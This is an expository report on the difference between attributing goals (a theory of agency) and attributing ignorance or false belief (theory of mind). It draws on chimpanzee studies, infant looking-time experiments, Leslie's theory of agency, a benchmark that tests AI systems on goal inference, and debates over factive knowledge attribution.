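# Theory of agency and theory of mind: attributing goals, knowledge and ignorance

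## What the two terms mean and where they come from

Mental-state attribution is the ability to explain and predict another being's behaviour by ascribing mental states to it, such as wants, perceptions, knowledge and beliefs. Most psychologists call this whole ability "theory of mind", though some say "mindreading" or "mentalizing". One division within it has a large effect on how often an observer interprets others correctly. An observer can read a being's behaviour as the pursuit of something it wants in a world whose facts they both know. The observer can also keep track of what the other being doesn't know, or is wrong about, because some information never reached it.

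An example shows the difference. A grape lies in box A and a carrot in box B, and both boxes are shut. A partner, who may open only one box and eat what is inside, opens B. Whether this means that the partner likes carrots depends on what the partner saw beforehand.

If the partner watched the grape go into box A and the carrot into box B, then a partner who opens B is choosing the carrot over the grape, and an onlooker can expect more such choices. If the partner saw nothing, opening B was a guess and is almost no evidence of taste, though it might reveal a habit of reaching to one side. Now suppose the partner saw the grape in B and the carrot in A, and someone swapped them while the partner was away. The partner opens B expecting the grape, so the choice is evidence of a taste for grapes even though the partner gets the carrot.

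The hand moves the same way each time, so watching it closely cannot separate the cases. An onlooker who interprets the act by what the boxes actually contain will always conclude that the partner wants the carrot. That is right for the partner who watched, unsupported for the partner who saw nothing, and backwards for the partner who missed the swap. Predictions can go wrong for the same reason. An onlooker who knows that the partner loves grapes, and who considers only where the grape is, will always predict box A, but the partner who missed the swap will go to B.

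Some fixed terms make such cases easier to discuss. The *observer* is the one who attributes mental states, and the *target* is the one to whom the observer attributes them. *Information access* is what has reached a target through perception, testimony or memory; for an AI system it is what has come in through training data, the prompt and tools. The order of arrival matters too. A partner who saw the swap and a partner who missed it have both seen a grape in box B, and they differ only in what they saw next. The ordered record is the target's *access history*. With these words the two labels of the title can have exact meanings:

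An observer with a *theory of agency* models a target by what the target wants and what it knows about the world, and treats the observer's own view of the world as the way the world is.

*Theory of mind*, in the narrow sense, means that the observer also models what the target does not know or gets wrong because of the information that did or did not reach it.

An observer with only a theory of agency assumes that the target knows what the observer knows. This works well much of the time, because two beings in the same place usually share most of the knowledge relevant to what they are doing. Theory of mind in the narrow sense adds to theory of agency. For example, the partner who missed the swap opens B because they like grapes and are mistaken about the boxes.

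### A question about chimpanzees

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has one. They meant that an individual with a theory of mind imputes mental states to himself and to others. They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe such states directly, and because whoever infers them can use them to predict behaviour. The states they listed include purpose or intention, which they thought people impute most widely, as well as knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing and pretending.

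Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee who had undergone ten years of laboratory testing. She watched thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that were too high, too far outside the cage, behind a box, or behind a box full of cement blocks. A trainer froze the tape on its last seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution (the man stepping onto a box, for instance), and left the room to avoid giving her cues. Sarah picked the solution on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the problem with the cement blocks. In other tapes, an actor was locked in a cage, shivered beside a heater that wasn't working, tried to play an unplugged phonograph, or held a hose that was not attached to its tap. Sarah made no errors when the choice was between a key, a burning wick, a plugged-in cord and an attached hose. When she had to tell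 an intact key from a twisted or broken one, or make similar distinctions for the other objects, she made one error in eight choices.

Premack and Woodruff could rule out that Sarah was just matching objects in the photograph to objects on the tape, because every object in the banana problems appeared in all of those tapes. They acknowledged that they were less able to rule out that she was completing familiar sequences. They favoured the interpretation that Sarah ascribed to the man a desire for the bananas and knowledge of how to get them.

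Those two ascriptions need separate support, and the tapes support the first far better. They never required Sarah to attribute to the actor a view of the scene that differed from her own. For example, a person who fiddles with an unplugged phonograph may not have noticed the plug, but an animal can pick the plugged-in cord just by knowing what makes a phonograph play. Premack and Woodruff pointed out that Sarah's choice of photograph might indicate what she thought the actor would do, what she thought he should do, or what she would like to see him do, and only the first of these is a prediction about the actor.

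They also described an alternative they called empathy, in which Sarah understands the actor's goal and picks what she would do in his place. They called this a "theory of mind restricted to purpose", since it doesn't assume that the animal infers anything about what others know. To test it, they varied the actor. For Keith, her favourite trainer, Sarah chose the photograph of a good outcome eight times out of eight. For an acquaintance she showed no affection for, she did so only twice in eight, and otherwise picked photographs of failures or mishaps, such as the man falling over the box. Her liking for particular pictures explained some of this difference, but an effect remained after a rough control for it. They reasonably took the result as evidence against empathy, since Sarah was not simply choosing what she would do herself. But it doesn't show that she was thinking about what either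 man knew, because she could wish someone ill without considering what he knew.

The paper's one completed test involving differences in knowledge found no effect. Sarah saw a four-year-old girl and a woman face the same six tasks, and chose the correct action equally often for both. The researchers realised afterwards that children of four and a half can do all six tasks, so there may have been no difference for Sarah to detect.

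A better test was under way when Premack and Woodruff wrote their paper. A chimpanzee was to choose among 100 opaque containers on the advice of one of two trainers. The trainer in a red hat was always present when someone hid the food, and always pointed to a wrong container. The trainer in a green hat stood at the back of the chimpanzee's room during the hiding, could see nothing, and guessed. With 100 containers, the guesser was nearly always wrong, so both trainers' advice was about equally bad. If the chimpanzee resented only the trainer in the red hat, it would be distinguishing a liar from someone who did not know, based on what each had been in a position to see. The paper gives no result, but it offers what Premack and Woodruff called the most compelling of all possible guesses, that inferences about motivation will come before inferences about knowledge, both across species and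 as a child grows.

### Why the commentators asked for a false belief

Several of the journal's published replies to the article, including Dennett's *Beliefs about Beliefs* (1978), raised a difficulty about evidence. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) restates it with an example. One individual knows that there is chocolate in a basket and sees another searching for food. The first correctly predicts that the second will look in the basket, but can do so without thinking about the second's beliefs, because the chocolate really is there. Whenever the searcher's belief is true, an observer who reasons from that belief will make the same prediction as one who reasons only from where the food is, so an experimenter cannot tell which the observer did.

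The remedy is to make the belief false. If someone believes an object is in one place when it is in another, the object's actual location no longer gives the correct prediction of where they will look. The partner who missed the swap in the two-box example has this kind of false belief. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on this idea in 1983, and Simon Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it two years later. In the simpler version, Sally puts something in her basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back.

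This argument identifies the case in which an observer's success is hardest to explain without theory of mind. Bloom and German argue that theory of mind involves more than attributing false beliefs. A child can fail a false-belief test for reasons that have little to do with understanding minds, such as trouble following the story or setting aside where the object really is. Some children too young to pass the test also seem to respond to what others know. Bloom and German cite an experiment by Daniela O'Neill in which two-year-olds saw someone put a toy on a high shelf while a parent was either present or absent. When the children later asked the parent for help, they were more likely to name the toy and gesture towards its location if the parent had been absent.

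The absent parent had not seen where the toy went, like the partner who saw neither the grape nor the carrot, but as far as anyone knows had no false belief about it. Ignorance also makes the target's view differ from the observer's, so the narrow definition of theory of mind above covers what a target doesn't know as well as what it gets wrong. Ignorance is harder to use as proof of theory of mind, though, because an observer who realises that the partner saw nothing can make no firm prediction about which box the partner will open, while one who realises that the partner missed the swap can name the box.

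### Leslie's three levels

The label "theory of agency" has a separate history. In *A Theory of Agency*, a chapter from the 1990s, Leslie aims to describe the mental mechanisms with which infants begin to learn about the behaviour of others. He capitalises Agent because he uses the word for a type of object. A person is still an Agent while someone else is pushing him about, but a stone is not an Agent even when it causes a window to break. Growth and reproduction play no part in the notion, so it differs from that of a living thing. Agents differ from other objects in three classes of properties, and he proposes that the mind tracks each class with a separate mechanism.

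The lowest level covers an Agent's mechanical properties. Leslie uses the term FORCE for an intuitive notion distinct from force in physics. Moving objects carry FORCE and pass it on when they touch something. An ordinary object must get FORCE from outside, but an Agent has an internal and renewable source of it, so it can start moving by itself. A mechanism called ToBy, short for "theory of body", handles these mechanical properties.

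His evidence for it includes an experiment with Stephanie Keeble on six-month-olds. One group watched a film in which an object struck another, which immediately moved off. A second group watched a version with a short pause between the impact and the movement, which for adults destroys the impression of a push. Once the infants had lost interest, each group saw its own film backwards. This changed the directions and the order of events equally in both films, but it swapped the pusher and the pushed only in the film with a push. The infants who had seen that film recovered more interest, which is decent evidence that they saw a push as having a direction. Understanding at this level concerns only objects in contact, here and now, and it treats the partner in the two-box example as a thing that moves by itself and lifts a lid.

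The next level consists of actional properties, which means that Agents act in pursuit of goals and react to what they perceive. Leslie holds that this needs a different mechanism because the relations no longer depend on contact. When the partner reaches for the lid, the food has not yet been eaten and may never be. The goal is, in Leslie's phrase, "at a little distance in time". Perception works at a distance in space, since an Agent reacts to things it is not touching. Leslie gives the example of a man hammering a nail into a piece of wood, who makes exactly the same motion whether he is building a house or a boat.

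Leslie assigns this work to the first of two systems in what he calls the theory of mind mechanism, or ToMM. This system lets an infant recognize that one Agent is harming another or helping it (the goal of one furthers the goal of the other). He thinks this understanding begins during the first year, probably in the second half.

The third level deals with cognitive properties and belongs to the second system of ToMM. At this level, the observer relates an Agent to information. In Leslie's example, John jumps into a shop doorway because he thinks it is raining, but it is not. The nonexistent rain explains why John jumped, though it could never explain why he was wet. People ordinarily learn about causes by noting which circumstances go with which outcomes, but a child cannot observe rain that does not exist. Leslie therefore concludes that the child must already have a suitable form of representation.

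That form is a relation with three places, for an Agent, an aspect of reality, and a proposition. Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, spells it out with a mother who talks into a banana. The child who understands her represents that mother PRETENDS (of) the banana (that) "it is a telephone". The word in capitals names her attitude and ties the other parts together. The partner who missed the swap fits the same pattern:

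the partner BELIEVES (of) box B (that) "it holds the grape"

The description needs the partner, the box and the proposition. Without the partner, it is just a false statement about a box. Without the box, the thought about a grape isn't tied to any place in the room, so the observer can't predict a reach from it. Without the proposition, only the partner and a box with a carrot in it remain, which is how the goal-reading system would describe the situation, and the observer makes the wrong prediction again. The observer must also keep the proposition about the grape from affecting their own view of the boxes. Leslie calls this decoupling. The observer stores the proposition as a report of information, cut off from its normal effects, so the whole description can be true even when the proposition inside it is false.

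ToBy's descriptions feed the goal-reading system, whose descriptions feed the attitude system, so it should be possible to have the lower levels without the top one. Leslie thought childhood autism came close to this, with the attribution of attitudes specifically impaired and goal-reading relatively spared. He made a similar judgement about great apes in a footnote. He called the evidence that they understand aspects of goal-directed action "reasonably good", citing Premack and Woodruff's work with Sarah, but the evidence that they understand attitudes to propositions seemed to him "much flimsier". He was judging the evidence of the early 1990s, before much of the experimental work on apes was done.

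### Two labels and a convention

Leslie uses "theory of Agency" for all three levels, including attitudes, and his theory of mind mechanism covers goals as well as beliefs. Premack and Woodruff also counted attributing a purpose as theory of mind, and most psychologists have kept that broad use. None of them contrasts the two terms. The contrast is therefore this report's own convention, and either term may have a broader meaning elsewhere.

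Earlier work made similar distinctions but divided mental states slightly differently. Premack and Woodruff's "theory of mind restricted to purpose" leaves out knowledge, whereas a theory of agency lets the observer assume that the target knows what the observer knows. Leslie puts goals and perception at an actional level and attitudes to propositions at a cognitive level, which makes the partner who saw nothing hard to classify. An observer who can reason only at the actional level might register that this partner never looked at the boxes. At the cognitive level, the observer would need a proposition that the partner takes to be true, and the partner may have none about the contents of box B.

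## How observers work out what an agent wants

When the partner in the two-box example opens box B, an observer sees a hand lift a lid and a carrot disappear, but has to infer what the partner wants. To do this, the observer must judge both that the moving thing has goals and that a particular goal explains what it did.

Much of the evidence on how people work out what an agent wants comes from studies of infants. Infants can't answer questions, so researchers show them the same event repeatedly, then change part of it and time how long they look. Infants tend to look longer at an event that goes against what they expected.

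### What marks something as an agent

Premack and Leslie thought that infants identify agents by whether they start moving on their own. *Psychological reasoning in infancy* (Baillargeon, Scott and Bian, 2016) reviews experiments in which self-propelled movement was not enough. In one series, twelve-month-olds watched an oval covered in green fibre repeatedly approach the same one of two objects. When the objects swapped places, the infants did not seem to expect the oval to approach either one. But if it had first "talked" with an experimenter, answering English with beeps, they looked longer when it approached the object it had previously passed over. The effect disappeared if the oval beeped while the experimenter stayed silent, or if the experimenter talked and got no answer.

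In another experiment, five-month-olds saw a box move back and forth by itself. Two objects then appeared, and the box approached one of them. The infants treated this as a choice too, unless the box had a long handle that ran out through the side wall of the stage, where someone might have been pushing it. Baillargeon and colleagues conclude that infants look for signs that a thing controls its own actions, such as responding to what happens around it or choosing between targets or routes. Infants also learn to use features such as faces, fur and a human shape as shortcuts for recognising agents. At about six months, they attributed a goal to a humanoid robot even when it took the same detour every time, but to a plain box only when it varied its route.

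Infants do not always need to see these cues before they attribute a goal. Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, a thesis that reviews this literature, describes an experiment in which nine- and twelve-month-olds attributed a goal to a ball that flew over a barrier, although from what they saw, someone might have thrown it. In another, twelve-month-olds attributed a goal to a ball even after seeing another ball knock it into motion. So at least older infants seem to treat a path that suits the obstacles along it as evidence of a goal in its own right.

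### How an observer picks out the goal

A person who reaches for a toy on the left may want that toy, or may just be reaching to the left. In 1998, Amanda Woodward tested how infants interpret such a reach. Infants watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys, such as a ball on the left with a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. In one test the hand took a new path to the ball, and in the other it took its old path and grasped the bear. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand grasped the bear, as if they had expected it to reach for the ball wherever the ball was. Five-month-olds showed a similar but weaker pattern.

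Nine-month-olds did not show the pattern when an arm-sized inanimate object touched the toy, which makes it less likely that the infants were just remembering which toy something had touched. Infants may also attribute goals to objects, since five-month-olds treated the self-moving box as having made a choice. Woodward's object may not have produced the pattern because it lacked any sign of being an agent.

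The toy that the hand passes over matters as much as the toy it takes. In a variation that Baillargeon and colleagues describe, only one object was present at first. When a second appeared, infants had no expectation about which one the agent would reach for. Reaching for the only object available is poor evidence of liking it. If someone takes only toy ducks from a box of mostly toy frogs, infants infer that this person prefers ducks. They also treat a preference as belonging to one individual. From nine months, infants who have seen one person repeatedly choose a toy don't expect a newcomer to choose it.

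Some actions only make sense as steps towards something else. Twelve-month-olds saw a person open one of two containers, each holding a toy, and take out the toy inside. After the toys were swapped, the infants looked longer when the person grasped the same container as before than when the person grasped the other one, which now held the original toy. They had apparently understood that the person opened the container to get the toy.

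An observer can also learn how much an agent wants something from how hard the agent works to get it. Shari Liu's *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants* describes an experiment in which a character jumped a low barrier to reach a yellow figure but refused a medium one. To reach a blue figure, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. When both figures were then available with no barriers, ten-month-olds looked longer if the character chose the yellow one. The result was the same when slopes or gaps replaced the barriers, and no single feature of the movement, such as speed or path length, could explain it across all three versions.

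### The principle of rational action

Learning from effort in this way assumes that agents do not usually waste it. *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether infants make that assumption. Twelve-month-olds watched an animated film in which a small circle reached a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The researchers then removed the rectangle, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight to the large circle.

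The infants looked longer at the jump, although it was familiar and the straight path was new. If they had been responding only to how the movement looked, they should have looked longer at the straight path. A second group had seen the same jumps, but with the rectangle behind the small circle, where it blocked nothing. These infants looked about equally at the two endings, which suggests that they had stopped predicting what the agent would do because its jumps had no purpose.

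Csibra and Gergely (1998), in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations*, explain such results with a scheme that has three parts: an action, a goal, and the constraints of the situation. The *principle of rational action* connects them. A goal explains an action only if, given the constraints, the action is the most justifiable available way of reaching that goal. Because the principle ties the three parts together, an observer who has any two can work out the third:

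- *Goal and situation give the action.* The small circle is heading for the large one and nothing is in the way, so it should go straight.
- *Action and goal give the situation.* In a later film that Wik describes, a screen hid whatever the agent was jumping over. Twelve-month-olds looked longer when the screen came away and there was no obstacle behind it, so they had apparently assumed that there was one.
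- *Action and situation give the goal.* Other twelve-month-olds inferred a likely goal from a film that never showed where the action ended.

Nine-month-olds did not show the same pattern in the last two experiments, though they can predict a new action when they have seen the original action, its goal and the obstacle. Inferring an unseen obstacle or goal may be harder than predicting what an agent will do once an obstacle is gone.

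The chimpanzee Sarah faced an inference of the first kind when she chose photographs of solutions to a man's problems. Each tape gave her the goal and the situation, and she had to supply the action. The scheme predicts her success, but she had no test like the one given to the second group of infants, who saw the same movement when it served no purpose. Without that comparison, it's hard to tell whether Sarah chose the action because it suited the situation or because she had learned how people usually reach high bananas.

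Infants also respond to how much effort an agent wastes. In an experiment by Liu and Elizabeth Spelke, six-month-olds watched an agent leap over tall barriers and then a low one. They looked longer when it jumped much higher than it needed to than when it only just cleared the low barrier. A rule such as "agents go around obstacles" would not distinguish those jumps, so the infants must have been comparing something like the effort each one took. Liu points out that the result doesn't show how infants measure effort, which could be by distance, time or force.

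Looking-time experiments are often small, so their combined results matter. Wik pooled 15 papers on the efficiency effect, covering 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. In the 36 conditions where the agent had first acted efficiently, infants looked longer at the inefficient action by 0.43 standard deviations. In the 17 control conditions, the difference was close to zero (−0.07), which supports the idea that infants stop expecting efficiency from an agent that has already been inefficient.

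A broader analysis of 76 studies, *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024), found a smaller effect. The studies tested how 1,899 infants reason about objects and agents. Infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a difference of 0.29 standard deviations. They also looked longer at expected events that were visually new, but different factors predicted the two effects. For instance, the effect of visual novelty was larger in studies that had waited for infants' interest to drop, while the effect of unexpectedness was not. This is evidence that visual novelty doesn't explain all the findings in the literature. One test for publication bias found signs of it and another did not, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller. The effect seems real, but because it is an average over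 many infants, it is a weak guide to what any one infant expected.

### Whether the infants are reading minds

Gergely and colleagues first took their result to show that infants adopt the "intentional stance", Dennett's term for predicting something's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Three years later, Csibra and Gergely argued for a more modest interpretation, since the scheme works even if the infant considers only the obstacle and the end state as she herself represents them, without assuming that the agent represents them too.

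They illustrate the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" explains the crossing by its outcome, while "It wanted to be on the other side" explains it by a desire the chicken had before it set off. They think infants start with the first kind of explanation and later build the second from it, but accept that their experiments cannot rule out that the infants were already attributing desires.

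An observer with a theory of agency assumes that the target wants things and knows what the observer knows about the scene. An observer who uses the bare scheme assumes neither, but often predicts the same actions. The bare scheme is attractive as an explanation because it requires less of a nine-month-old, but researchers can't tell from looking times alone which explanation is right.

### Whether a goal needs a belief

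Even if an observer can attribute goals without thinking about beliefs, nothing might be able to *have* goals without having beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson held a view of this kind. *Animal Agency* (Steward, 2009) describes his view as being that no creature without language could be an intentional agent, because acting intentionally is inseparable from having beliefs and being able to ascribe them to others.

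Steward thinks the concept of an agent is less demanding than that. She starts from Wittgenstein's remark about a cock that calls the hens by crowing. The scene looks quite different if one imagines that the crowing physically causes the hens to move, so people must ordinarily see more in it. But they need not think the cock believes that crowing will bring the hens over. If a cockerel suddenly crosses the farmyard, people might say that it saw a dog, wanted shade or was trying to get nearer the hens. Seeing, wanting and trying can be described without a "that" clause, and Steward doubts that any of them is really an attitude to a proposition.

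She proposes four conditions for being an agent:

1. It can move at least some parts of what people think of as its body.
2. It is a centre of some form of subjectivity.
3. It has at least rudimentary states such as trying, wanting or perceiving.
4. It settles some of its own bodily movements, in the sense that nothing necessitates them beforehand.

Steward argues that a paramecium does not qualify as an agent because a few simple equations govern its movement through the water and leave nothing for it to settle. None of the four conditions mentions belief. The fourth is contentious in another way, because anyone who thinks that earlier causes fix every movement would have to deny that agents exist. Steward's claim is about what the concept of agency involves, and she does not claim to have shown that any animal meets all four conditions.

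A defender of Davidson could reply that wanting shade doesn't explain why the cockerel ran to the barn unless it also took there to be shade there. When there is shade at the barn and the cockerel can see it, "it saw the shade" completes the explanation. But suppose the cockerel runs from a coat on a fence post. There was no dog for it to see, and seeing a coat doesn't explain why it ran. The natural explanation is that it took the coat for a dog. Steward could call this a misperception rather than a full belief, but the explanation would still have to include a state that can be wrong.

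Her argument succeeds on its main point, that people can see the cockerel as an agent and explain most of what it does without the concept of belief. The reply is right that a goal explains an action only together with some view of the situation. In Csibra and Gergely's scheme, the observer supplies that view, so the scheme doesn't need beliefs as long as the observer and the agent view the situation the same way.

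### A test for machines

*Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts several of the infant experiments into a test for AI systems. Simple shapes move around a grid seen from above. The system watches eight trials in which an agent behaves consistently, then a ninth that ends in either an expected or an unexpected way. It passes if the unexpected ending produces the larger prediction error. One task is modelled on Woodward's study and another on the jumping-circle study. Others test whether the system ties a preference to one agent, and whether it expects an agent to fetch a key only when a locked barrier blocks its way.

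Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks on the benchmark's 28,000 practice episodes. Two learned to predict the agent's actions and the third to predict the next frame of the video. On one of the efficiency tasks, all three chose correctly in over 99% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On the task modelled on Woodward's, they scored 26%, 48% and 48%. The two that scored 48% tended to predict that the agent would go to whichever object was closer. The one that scored 26% had learned that the agent preferred a place, the interpretation that Woodward's infants seem to have rejected.

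So the networks had learned that agents take short paths, but not what the paths were for. Two of them also kept expecting efficiency from an agent that had taken detours with no obstacle in the way, whereas infants stop expecting it. These results are from 2021 and concern small networks trained for this one test, so they don't show what current systems can do.

The benchmark's design matters more here than the old scores, because even a perfect score would be evidence only of a theory of agency. Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left out what agents perceive and believe, and they describe goal reasoning as only one possible component of theory of mind. The main version of the grid is fully observable, so an agent can see everything the system can.

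### Where the scheme fails

The scheme fails for the partner who likes grapes, missed the swap and opens box B. An observer who reasons from the action and the actual contents of the boxes infers that the partner wanted the carrot. That inference satisfies the principle of rational action, because opening B is the most efficient way to get a carrot, so the observer has no sign of the mistake. If the partner has chosen grapes all week, the partner's taste will seem to have changed.

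If box B had been empty, no goal in the room would have justified opening it. The observer would then be in the position of the infants who watched the circle jump over nothing, and might well stop trying to predict the partner. The same uninformed partner therefore seems to have a strange preference if the box contains something and to be irrational if it is empty.

Csibra and Gergely acknowledge that the scheme fails when someone acts on a false belief. They keep the principle but apply it to an imagined situation in which box B holds the grape, so opening B to get the grape is rational. They compare this to the introduction of imaginary numbers, which allowed mathematicians to take the square root of any real number. The imagined situation becomes a belief once the observer treats it as something in the partner's mind that guides what the partner does. Under the original scheme, the observer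 could influence the partner only by changing the situation, for instance by holding the lid shut. An observer who thinks about beliefs can also tell the partner about the swap.

Evidence suggests that infants sometimes go beyond the original scheme. Baillargeon and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Luo and Baillargeon in which a person sat behind two screens, one transparent and one opaque, with an object in front of each. Twelve-month-olds could see both objects, but the person could see only the one in front of the transparent screen, and she reached for it repeatedly. The experimenters then removed the screens, swapped the objects, and had her reach for one of them. The infants looked equally long whichever she chose, so they had not taken her earlier reaches as a preference. If they had relied on everything they could see themselves, they would have concluded that she preferred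 the first object.

A second group saw the same reaches, but first the person herself put the hidden object in front of the opaque screen. These infants did expect her to keep choosing the first object. She couldn't see the hidden object while she reached in either condition, so the infants must have taken into account something that happened earlier. They may have understood whether she knew about the hidden object. Or they may have treated only the objects she had seen or handled as her options, and compared her choice with those, without representing her ignorance.

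## What it takes to represent knowledge, ignorance and false belief

The infants who watched a person reach past an object she couldn't see may have understood that she didn't know about it, or they may have just left it out of the options they considered for her. An observer can also treat a fact that someone else doesn't know in several other ways.

### Five ways to handle a missing fact

Suppose again that the grape is in box A and the carrot in box B, and that the partner prefers grapes. The observer knows where the food is and that the partner never learned this.

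| What the observer does | What the observer then expects |
|---|---|
| Stores nothing about how the partner stands to the fact | Nothing in particular, or only old habits, such as reaching to the right |
| Stores that the partner does not know whether the grape is in A or B | A guess, and a peek or a question first if the partner realises that they don't know |
| Stores that the partner believes the grape is in B | The partner opens B and is surprised by the carrot |
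| Stores that the partner has never considered that the boxes might hold food | The partner opens neither box and asks nothing |
| Applies a behaviour rule, such as "people go back to where they last saw food" | The partner opens B after missing the swap; no expectation if the partner saw no food |

On a single trial, an observer who represents a partner as ignorant behaves the same as one who represents nothing about the partner's knowledge, because neither has a reason to expect the partner to choose one box over the other. The difference shows over many trials. A partner who doesn't know which of two boxes holds the grape should find it about half the time, and would pick the right box ten times in a row by luck in only about one of every thousand runs of ten. After such a streak, an observer who thinks of the partner as ignorant should start to suspect a peephole, while an observer who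 has stored nothing has no reason to be surprised.

An observer should attribute a false belief to the partner who missed the swap, but not to the partner who saw nothing. A visitor who takes the boxes for furniture isn't even wondering what is in them. Telling the visitor that one of the boxes holds a grape doesn't reveal which one, but it gives the visitor a reason to open a box or ask. One person can also be in two of these conditions at once. The partner who missed the swap is wrong about where the grape is, and may never have considered that anyone would move it. A more suspicious partner would come back wondering whether someone had moved the grape, and would check before choosing if the rules allowed it.

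The behaviour rule gives the same prediction for the missed swap as attributing a false belief does, without mentioning minds. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, argued that nothing is gained by assuming chimpanzees interpret regularities in behaviour as signs of mental states. They have a point about any single result, since a sceptic who knows the result can write a rule to fit it. But suppose a friend phones the partner to say that the food has changed places. An observer who attributes beliefs can now expect the partner to open A. An observer who relies on the rule needs another rule about phone calls, and can learn it only by seeing how people behave after them.

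### Attributing only what is true

A mental state is *factive* if its content must be true. The partner can believe that the grape is in box B when it is in A, but cannot know or see that it is in B. Phillips and Norby, in *Factive Theory of Mind*, argue that an observer who can attribute only factive states may still have a genuine theory of mind. On their account, the observer must *track* the target's view of the world, updating their model of the target when that view changes. The observer must also keep this model *separate* from their own view, using the model to predict the target and their own view to decide what to do.

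They compare the two views to maps, and treat a map as a list of statements. In the example, the observer's map contains "the grape is in A" and "the carrot is in B". What the observer can put on the partner's map depends on the observer's abilities:

- *Without theory of mind*, the partner's map is always identical to the observer's.
- *With factive theory of mind*, the partner's map can leave out statements that are on the observer's map, but it cannot contradict any of them.
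- *With non-factive theory of mind*, the partner's map can also contain the opposite of something on the observer's map, such as "the grape is not in A".

An observer limited to factive states can only cross out both statements for the partner who missed the swap. The observer cannot add "the grape is in B", because it contradicts their own map, and so cannot predict that the partner will open B. This is still an improvement on theory of agency, because the observer no longer confidently expects the partner to open A and has no reason to conclude that a partner who opens B wants the carrot.

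Phillips and Norby defend the lower standard with a comparison to research on number. To test whether infants represent number, researchers vary how many dots they show while holding other features constant, such as the area the dots cover. They don't require infants to understand that numbers can be negative. Similarly, Phillips and Norby think representing a false belief is convincing evidence of theory of mind but a poor minimum requirement.

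They add that people also need to think about something contrary to fact when they work out what would have happened if events had gone differently, so this ability isn't specific to reasoning about minds. Young children who fail spoken false-belief tests also tend to fail simple questions about what would have happened, though they can answer very similar questions about what will happen if something occurs.

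In *How relevant to the psychology of mindreading is knowledge-first epistemology?*, an essay for Cognition and Culture, the philosopher Pierre Jacob argues that this comparison is misleading. Someone can attribute a false belief to Sally without noticing that it is false, but someone who asks what would have happened has to recognise that it didn't happen. Jacob accepts that both tasks require entertaining a thought that conflicts with one's own beliefs. That is enough for Phillips and Norby's main point, since a child who can't do this would fail both tasks.

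### Knowing less and knowing more

So far the observer has known more than the target, which Phillips and Norby call altercentric ignorance. In the reverse case, egocentric ignorance, the target knows something that the observer does not. Suppose the partner watched someone fill the boxes while the observer was out of the room. The observer cannot make the partner's map by crossing out statements on their own, because the partner's map contains statements that theirs lacks. The observer can't add the missing statements either, because an observer who knew which ones to add would already know what the partner knows.

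Phillips and Norby's solution is a set of maps. On one, the grape is in box A and the carrot is in box B, and on the other they are swapped. The observer thinks the partner has one of these maps but cannot tell which. With one grape and ten boxes, there would be ten maps. The observer cannot predict which box the partner will open, but can predict that a partner who likes grapes will find the grape on the first try. Once the partner opens a box, the observer learns where the grape was.

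An observer can learn from what other people know even without being able to predict what they will do. In *Knowledge before Belief*, Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues argue that learning from others is a primary function of attributing knowledge. They use four features to recognise when someone is attributing knowledge. An observer can attribute knowledge only of what the observer takes to be true, but can credit others with knowing more than the observer does. The knowledge can come through any of the senses or through inference. And a belief that is true only by luck does not count. In their example, John thinks he has a house key in his pocket. The key he is thinking of has fallen out, but his other jacket pocket holds another house key that he has forgotten about. His belief is true, but most people would not say that he knows it.

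"Knowledge before belief" (Phillips et al., 2021) concludes from evidence on nonhuman primates, children and adults that attributing knowledge is more basic than attributing belief. It doesn't claim that people build belief attributions out of knowledge attributions, and it allows that the two may be independent.

Phillips and Norby propose a diverse-knowledge task, which tests for theory of mind without using a false belief. The subject watches someone put a banana in one of two boxes in each of two rooms, while another agent can see only what happens in Room 2. The subject should expect the agent to go to the correct box in Room 2, but have no firm expectation about Room 1. When she fetches the bananas herself, she should go to the correct box in both rooms. She cannot do all this with a single map of where the bananas are that she uses for both herself and the agent.

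The design is a good test of whether a subject keeps two views separate. It is less informative about ignorance, because a subject who had stored nothing about the agent and the banana in Room 1 would also have no expectation there.

### Links that are on or off

In 2016, Alia Martin and Laurie Santos proposed that monkeys and apes store nothing in such cases. *Do non-human primates really represent others' ignorance?* (Horschler, Santos and MacLean, 2019) describes the hypothesis in terms of an *awareness relation* between an agent and a piece of information that the observer takes to be true. While the relation holds, the observer expects the agent to act on the information. When it doesn't, the observer represents no relation between the two, not even ignorance, and so has no expectation about what the agent will do. An article on the Association for Psychological Science's site quotes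 Martin and Santos as saying that other primates have no concept of information that is untrue or differs from what they know.

An observer of this kind expects the partner who watched both boxes being filled to open A. The partner who saw nothing never had a link, and the partner who missed the swap lost theirs when it happened. The observer therefore has no expectation about what either will do, and cannot tell a partner who is guessing from one who is mistaken.

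Phillips and Norby call this half a theory of mind. As they read it, the observer has a single map and applies either all of it or none of it to the agent. They object that this doesn't explain how an observer could predict that someone who saw a banana go into Box 1, but didn't see another go into Box 2, will go to Box 1. An observer who treats this person as aware of the situation would think they could go to either box, and an observer who treats them as unaware would have no prediction.

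Awareness relations can handle this case if each link concerns a single piece of information, which is how Horschler and colleagues describe them. The observer has a link for the first banana and none for the second, and so predicts Box 1. Phillips and Norby anticipate this reply and say that it makes the hypothesis equivalent to their own. The predictions do match here, but an observer could leave out the second banana without thinking of it as something the person doesn't know.

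An observer who represented someone as ignorant could also expect them to ask a question, or could deliberately keep them ignorant by moving an object while they were away. Horschler and colleagues argue that no evidence shows primates making positive predictions about what an ignorant agent will do, and this is the main reason to prefer the simpler hypothesis.

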